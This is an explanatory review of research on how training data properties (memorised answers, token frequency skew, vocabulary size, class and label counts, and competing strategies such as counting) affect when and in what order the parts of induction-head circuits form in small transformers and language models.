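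Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, could turn a delay into a permanent failure. Suppose the three parts have the same small size x. If g is the strength of the training signal and λ the rate of decay, each part grows at a rate of about g·x² and shrinks at a rate of λ·x, so it gets larger only if g·x is greater than λ. With enough repetition, g is large enough for this, and the parts grow slowly at first and then quickly. With too little, they shrink towards zero, and more training on the same data doesn't help. Aoyama and colleagues trained with weight decay but didn't vary it, so it isn't clear whether weight decay stopped the heads from forming.

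## How do token frequencies, vocabulary and memorised answers shift it?

Copying the next token from the context helps a model little if it can already predict that token without copying. Induction heads therefore tend to form later when the training data are easy to memorise, and sooner when the data contain many rare tokens or tokens whose usual successors vary. A larger vocabulary probably has some effects that delay induction heads and others that speed them up, and its net effect on language models is unknown. Most of these properties seem to change when the circuit forms rather than the order in which its parts form, but few experiments have tested the order directly.

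### How a stored answer uses up the error

When a model has already memorised an answer, an induction circuit that could supply the same answer has little to learn from, because training changes the weights in proportion to the remaining error. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of q, the loss pushes that token's logit up with a strength of 1 − q. Suppose "Turing" nearly always follows "Alan" in the training data, and the model has learned to give it a probability of 0.99. The remaining push is 0.01, compared with 0.98 if the probability were 0.02.

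Musat and colleagues turned this competition into a formula. They divide tokens into common ones, each with a usual partner, and rare ones, which never recur in another sequence and so leave nothing to memorise. Two quantities describe the data:

- f_r is the share of tokens that are rare.
- f_v is how often a common token's successor departs from its usual partner, as when a book on number theory mentions Alan Baker.

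Once the model has memorised the usual partners, the gradient on the induction circuit shrinks by the factor

f_r + (1 − f_r)·f_v

Suppose 10 per cent of tokens are rare and 10 per cent of common tokens have an unusual successor. Rare tokens then supply 10 per cent of the original gradient, and common tokens with an unusual successor supply another 9 per cent (0.9 × 0.1). The remaining gradient is 19 per cent of the original because stored associations already answer the other 81 per cent of cases.

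| Rare tokens (f_r) | Unusual successors (f_v) | Gradient left for induction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

A successor is unusual under f_v if it differs from the token's usual successor across all the training data, whereas a repeat is unreliable if the token's successor differs from the one earlier in the same text. In the theorem, the context always contains the right pair, so "Alan Baker" appears before the final "Alan".

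The proof works because the stored association only adds a fixed amount to one logit. It doesn't change how the logits respond to previous-token attention, matching or copying, so it can affect those parts only through the remaining error. On a rare token it adds nothing, so the gradient doesn't change. On a common token with an unusual successor, it raises the logit of the wrong answer, which leaves the circuit's gradient nearly unchanged.

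If the factor of 0.19 applied throughout training, plain gradient descent would take about five times as long to build the circuit. The delay would probably be smaller with Adam, which partly compensates for small gradients. The formula also assumes that the model has memorised the partners thoroughly. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, if all the other logits are equal, the usual partner's logit must be 9.2 higher than the rest to give that partner even a probability of one half.

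There is little evidence for the exact factor. In the run that Musat and colleagues describe in detail, 90 per cent of the tokens were rare, so the factor was at least 0.9 and the suppression was slight. That run does support the first step of the argument, because the stored association formed well before the induction circuit.

It also showed that a model can memorise an answer and still not give it. In a test where the context didn't contain the right pair, the model named the usual partner 99 per cent of the time when the researchers deleted everything except the stored association. The complete model did so only 22 per cent of the time, presumably because its induction circuit was still promoting tokens from the context. Accuracy tests can therefore miss a method that the model has learned but isn't using.

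On natural text, the suppression is probably milder at the time induction heads form. In Aoyama and colleagues' natural-language statistics, the next token had an average uncertainty of about 6.2 bits given the current one, equivalent to choosing between about 74 equally likely tokens. Memorised bigrams therefore leave most of the error in place. Stored phrases and facts remove more of it, but a model has probably learned few of them that early.

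### Rare classes and skewed frequencies

Chan and colleagues' image-labelling experiments fit this account. The labels were fixed, so a model could memorise them instead of using the context. When 90 per cent of sequences were bursty, raising the number of character classes from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Rotating and flipping the images to make 12,800 classes strengthened both effects.

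More classes slow memorisation partly because the model sees each class less often. But even after equal numbers of exposures per class, the model with 1,600 classes was still much slower to memorise.

Two other changes made memorising harder and increased in-context learning. In one, each character had several possible labels and kept the same one only within a sequence, which resembles raising f_v. In the other, the drawings within a class varied more. The second increase surprised Chan and colleagues because varied drawings also make it harder to recognise a character in the context, but the variation seems to have hampered memorisation even more.

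The classes in these experiments were equally common. Words aren't: their frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the item of rank x appears in proportion to

1/x^α

The exponent α sets how skewed the frequencies are, and is close to 1 in many languages. Chan and colleagues varied α in a dataset with 12,800 classes. At α = 0, where all classes are equally common, models learned in context but memorised almost nothing. As α rose, they memorised the ten most common classes and became worse at learning in context. At α = 1 they did both well. Accuracy on rare classes stayed at chance in the memory test at every α.

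An exponent of 1 may have worked because the ten most common classes then make up only about 29 per cent of draws, so memorising them leaves most of the data for in-context learning. At α = 2 they make up 94 per cent, and at α = 3 more than 99 per cent. If a model memorised only those ten, the share of draws left to train induction would fall from about 71 per cent to 6 per cent and then to less than 1 per cent.

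Chan and colleagues point out that the best exponent may well be different in other set-ups. It depends on the number of classes and the length of training, since a model that trains for longer can memorise rarer classes.

### Nine artificial languages

Skew had a different effect when Aoyama and colleagues looked for induction heads directly. They built nine artificial languages with 10,000 tokens each and varied three properties:

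- Token frequencies were uniform, Gaussian or Zipfian.
- Local dependency was present or absent. When present, the current token affects which token is likely to come next.
- Categories were present or absent. When present, tokens fall into groups with similar successors, somewhat like parts of speech.

A language without local dependency can't have categories, because all its tokens have the same next-token probabilities. That leaves nine combinations instead of twelve. The researchers generated text from each language at three levels of repetition.

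| Frequency and reliability of repeats | Six languages with local dependency | Three languages without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | No induction heads | No induction heads |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | Only in the Zipfian language with categories | No induction heads |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | Induction heads in all six | No induction heads |

The shape of the distribution and the categories mattered only in the middle row, near the repetition boundary. The one success there came from the language most like a natural one. Text generated from real bigram statistics had also produced induction heads at this level of repetition. But only one of the six results was positive, apparently with a single run per language, so chance could have played a part.

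The right-hand column is harder to explain. If memorising bigrams competes with learning induction, removing local dependency should help induction, since there are no bigrams left to memorise. Perhaps removing it also hinders induction, if learning bigrams gives tokens better embeddings.

But these languages also differed in uncertainty, which was 6.2 to 6.5 bits per token in the six with local dependency and 9.5 to 13.3 bits in the three without it. The result also depends on using the prefix-matching score.

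The two studies of skew don't really contradict each other. In the labelling task, a character completely determines its label, so greater skew lets a model memorise a few classes and stop needing the context. In the artificial languages, even perfect knowledge of the bigrams leaves dozens of plausible successors, so the context still helps. Greater skew may help here, for instance by giving a head many training examples of the most common tokens.

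### More characters to match, more labels to copy

Singh and colleagues changed the labels in every sequence so that the model could not memorise the answers. In this setup, increasing either the number of character classes or the number of labels delayed the transition.

To find out why, they clamped two of the three subcircuits and trained the third on different data.

| Change in the data | Learning to match | Learning to copy |
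|---|---|---|
| More character classes | Slower | About the same |
| More labels | About the same | Much slower |

One proposed explanation is that more classes require more precise matching and more labels require more precise copying. Another possibility is that the model gets less practice on each item. Each sequence shows two characters, so a given character appears in one of every 25 sequences with 50 classes, but one of every 250 with 500. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

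When Singh and colleagues supplied only the first layer, increasing either the number of classes or the number of labels slowed the formation of the rest of the circuit, and the loss curve alone couldn't show which subcircuit caused the delay. The same problem would arise in a study that supplied the previous-token computation and then tracked the formation of the induction head as a whole.

More classes helped in-context learning in Chan and colleagues' experiments but delayed it here, probably because only their models could memorise the answers. When labels are fixed, extra classes make memorising harder, which can outweigh the added difficulty of matching. When labels change, memorising isn't possible, so extra classes only make matching harder. The two papers also use different measures, since one mainly compares accuracy and the other compares timing.

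### Does a larger vocabulary delay induction?

Singh and colleagues suggest that their result on labels may matter for choosing a vocabulary size. A larger vocabulary fits more text into the same number of tokens, but it also gives the copying step more possible outputs, which could delay induction heads. In a language model, every token can be both matched and copied, so the delay could affect both steps.

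They didn't test this on language models. Aoyama and colleagues also expect vocabulary size to affect timing, but they compared tokenizers only by counting repeats, without training models on the alternatives. The table gives their counts for web text in sequences of 1,024 tokens. The last column is frequency times reliability.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Frequency | Reliability | Copying would be right |
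|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 32,128 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 8.3% |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 6.3% |
| LLaMA-3 | 128,256 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 5.4% |

A fourfold increase in vocabulary is associated with about a third fewer chances to copy. A small vocabulary often splits an unusual name into several tokens. When the name returns, its first token reliably predicts the second, so induction is useful there. A large vocabulary may store the whole name as one token, and the word after a name is much less predictable.

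There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Tokens in a larger vocabulary are rarer on average, so the model memorises their usual successors more slowly and leaves more error for induction to correct. A sequence with the same number of tokens also covers more text. It's hard to say which effects would be stronger. The labelling task is also much smaller in scale than a real vocabulary, since most of the clamping experiments used five labels and GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens.

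We can't tell from the existing language-model runs how vocabulary size affects the transition. Aoyama and colleagues used vocabularies of 50,257 tokens for natural text and 10,000 for artificial text, but the text also differed. A fair comparison would also need to fix either the number of tokens per sequence or the amount of text per sequence, because changing the tokenizer changes one of them.

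### When counting comes before induction

Like memorised answers, a cruder way of using the context can compete with an induction head. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) reports this in small two-layer transformers. The training sequences came from Markov chains with only two or three states. Each sequence had its own random transition probabilities, so memorising them didn't help.

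The best method is to look up what followed the current state earlier in the sequence. If state i has had N successors so far, and c of them were state j, the estimated probability that j comes next is

(c + 1) / (N + k)

where k is the number of states. With two states, if "b" has followed "a" three times out of four, the estimate is 4/6. The trained models approximate this with what Edelman and colleagues call statistical induction heads. Their second layer attends to everything that followed earlier copies of the current state.

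At first, the models predicted every state with equal probability. Their predictions then matched how often each state had appeared in the sequence, regardless of what came before it. After that, the models switched quite suddenly to using pairs of consecutive states.

The counting stage looks like a partly built induction circuit. If the second layer attends evenly to the whole context and copies the states there, its output is a count of how often each state appears. The three-number theory predicts the same behaviour from a model that has learned to copy but not yet to match.

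Counting may nevertheless delay induction. When Edelman and colleagues changed the training chains so that counting no longer helped, models learned the correct method faster. They did so even when tested on the original kind of chain, so the gain wasn't simply due to an easier test.

That result seems to conflict with Reddy's experiment, where most runs failed when guessing among the labels in the context no longer helped. Both results could be right. Reddy's model had to learn to copy eight labels, and the early stage helped it start. Copying two or three states is so easy that a model may not need that help, in which case the early stage would mostly hinder learning.

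Edelman and colleagues also found that the first layer's learning signal depends on how close the second layer is to its correct weights. This agrees with the theory that matching must begin before previous-token attention can grow. On the way to the correct solution, the first layer attended more to tokens an odd number of positions back, although only attending one position back is clearly useful.

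A likely reason is that some random chains tend to repeat a state and others tend to alternate. In both kinds, the correlation between states three steps apart has the same sign as the correlation between neighbours. For states two steps apart, this is true only in the chains that repeat, so the signals from the two kinds tend to cancel. A half-formed previous-token head may therefore spread its attention over positions one, three and five steps back, and the usual previous-token score would understate its development.

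### In-context learning that fades

Competition can also undo in-context learning after it has formed. In some of Chan and colleagues' runs, for example, the model shifted from using context to using memory. Singh and others reported in 2023 that in-context learning can disappear if training continues long enough, and Singh and colleagues cite this result as a motive for their clamping experiments.

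The suppression factor suggests how this could happen. When labels are fixed, a model can eventually memorise them all, which makes both f_r and f_v effectively zero. Induction then no longer lowers the loss, so training stops maintaining the circuit. Weight decay could weaken it, or another computation could take over its heads.

One half of the circuit can disappear while the other remains. In the 2025 experiments that reused a finished second layer, the donor model's first layer had lost its previous-token attention, but its second layer could still support induction. Someone who examined only late checkpoints of such a model could find the parts that match and copy without finding a previous-token head, and might wrongly conclude that the head was never needed.

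Language models may avoid complete fading because natural text keeps introducing names and phrases that no model could have memorised. Xu's three billion-parameter models, for example, still had induction heads at the end of training. In the Zipfian experiment with α = 1, in-context accuracy was also still high between steps 400,000 and 500,000, presumably because the rare classes still required in-context learning.

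### Can the data change the order of the parts?

Memorised answers, like burstiness, should mostly affect when the induction circuit forms, because the suppression factor that Musat and colleagues derived applies equally to every part of the circuit.

The numbers of classes and labels are more likely to affect the order, because each slows a different subcircuit. In the toy calculation with two parts, suppose a and b both start at 0.1, and a learns four times as fast because of the data. When a reaches 0.5, b is at 0.26, and the order reverses if b is the faster one. But in both cases the two parts reach half of their own final strength at almost the same time, because each needs the other in order to grow. A change in the data could therefore reverse the order in which the parts reach a fixed strength, but barely affect the order in which they reach half of their final strength.

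Singh and colleagues didn't report whether adding labels changes which part matures first when everything trains together.

A different task can also add stages before the final circuit. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer attention model with a small classifier on top. Each of three tasks gave the same 64 classes of item a different set of labels. The model saw four labelled items from one task and then had to label a fifth. The fifth item wasn't among the first four, so the model couldn't copy the answer and had to infer the task and recall the item's label for that task. A familiar example is seeing two countries with their capitals and then naming the capital of a third.

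With a single task, accuracy rose in one phase. With three tasks there were three phases, each with its own attention pattern.

| Phase | First layer | Second layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The final item attends to itself | The final item attends to itself | 30–40% |
| 2 | The final item attends to the labels | The final item attends to itself | About 75% |
| 3 | Each label attends to the item before it | The final item attends to the labels | 100% |

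In phase 1 the model ignores the context and picks one of the labels it has memorised for the item, which is right about a third of the time. In phase 2 it uses the labels in the context to rule out some answers. A simplified version with two tasks shows how. The final item then has two candidate labels. If the wrong one appears in the context, it belongs to another item and the model can eliminate it. With K classes and four examples, this happens with probability 4/(K − 1), so the expected accuracy is

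1/2 + 2/(K − 1)

That is 79 per cent with 8 classes but only 56 per cent with 32. The trained models came very close to these values.

The formula also explains why some phases disappear. With 128 or 256 classes, ruling out labels hardly helps, and models went straight from phase 1 to phase 3. With 32 classes, they skipped phase 1. More varied items and more skewed class frequencies also removed one or both of the early phases. Minegishi and colleagues say this is because memorising became harder. For skew, that explanation must apply mainly to the rarer classes, since greater skew made common classes easier to memorise in the labelling task. When one task was much more common than the others, the model memorised that task first and skipped phase 1 on the others.

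In phase 3, the first layer does what a previous-token head does in an induction circuit, at least at the labels. This previous-token attention developed late, after the model had learned to use the labels in another way. But the finished circuit isn't an induction circuit, because its second layer doesn't search for a matching item. The experiment therefore shows that the task can change what comes before previous-token attention, but not that the data can reorder the parts of an induction head.

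These phases could be hard to see in a real language model. When Minegishi and colleagues gave each layer two heads, accuracy rose smoothly. One head specialised in the memorised answers of phase 1. The other briefly showed the pattern of phase 2, at about step 30,000, before ending up with the pattern of phase 3. The phase 2 pattern was visible in the attention scores but not in the accuracy curve.

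In a trained GPT-2 XL, they found more attention from examples' labels to their text in early layers, and more attention from the final item to the labels in later ones. That matches the layout of the phase 3 circuit, but we can't tell from a finished model which part formed first. Aoyama and colleagues ran the largest set of experiments on how data affect induction in language models. They measured the induction head and the model's ability to continue a repeated sequence, but not the previous-token head, so their results can't show whether the data changed the order in which the two heads form.
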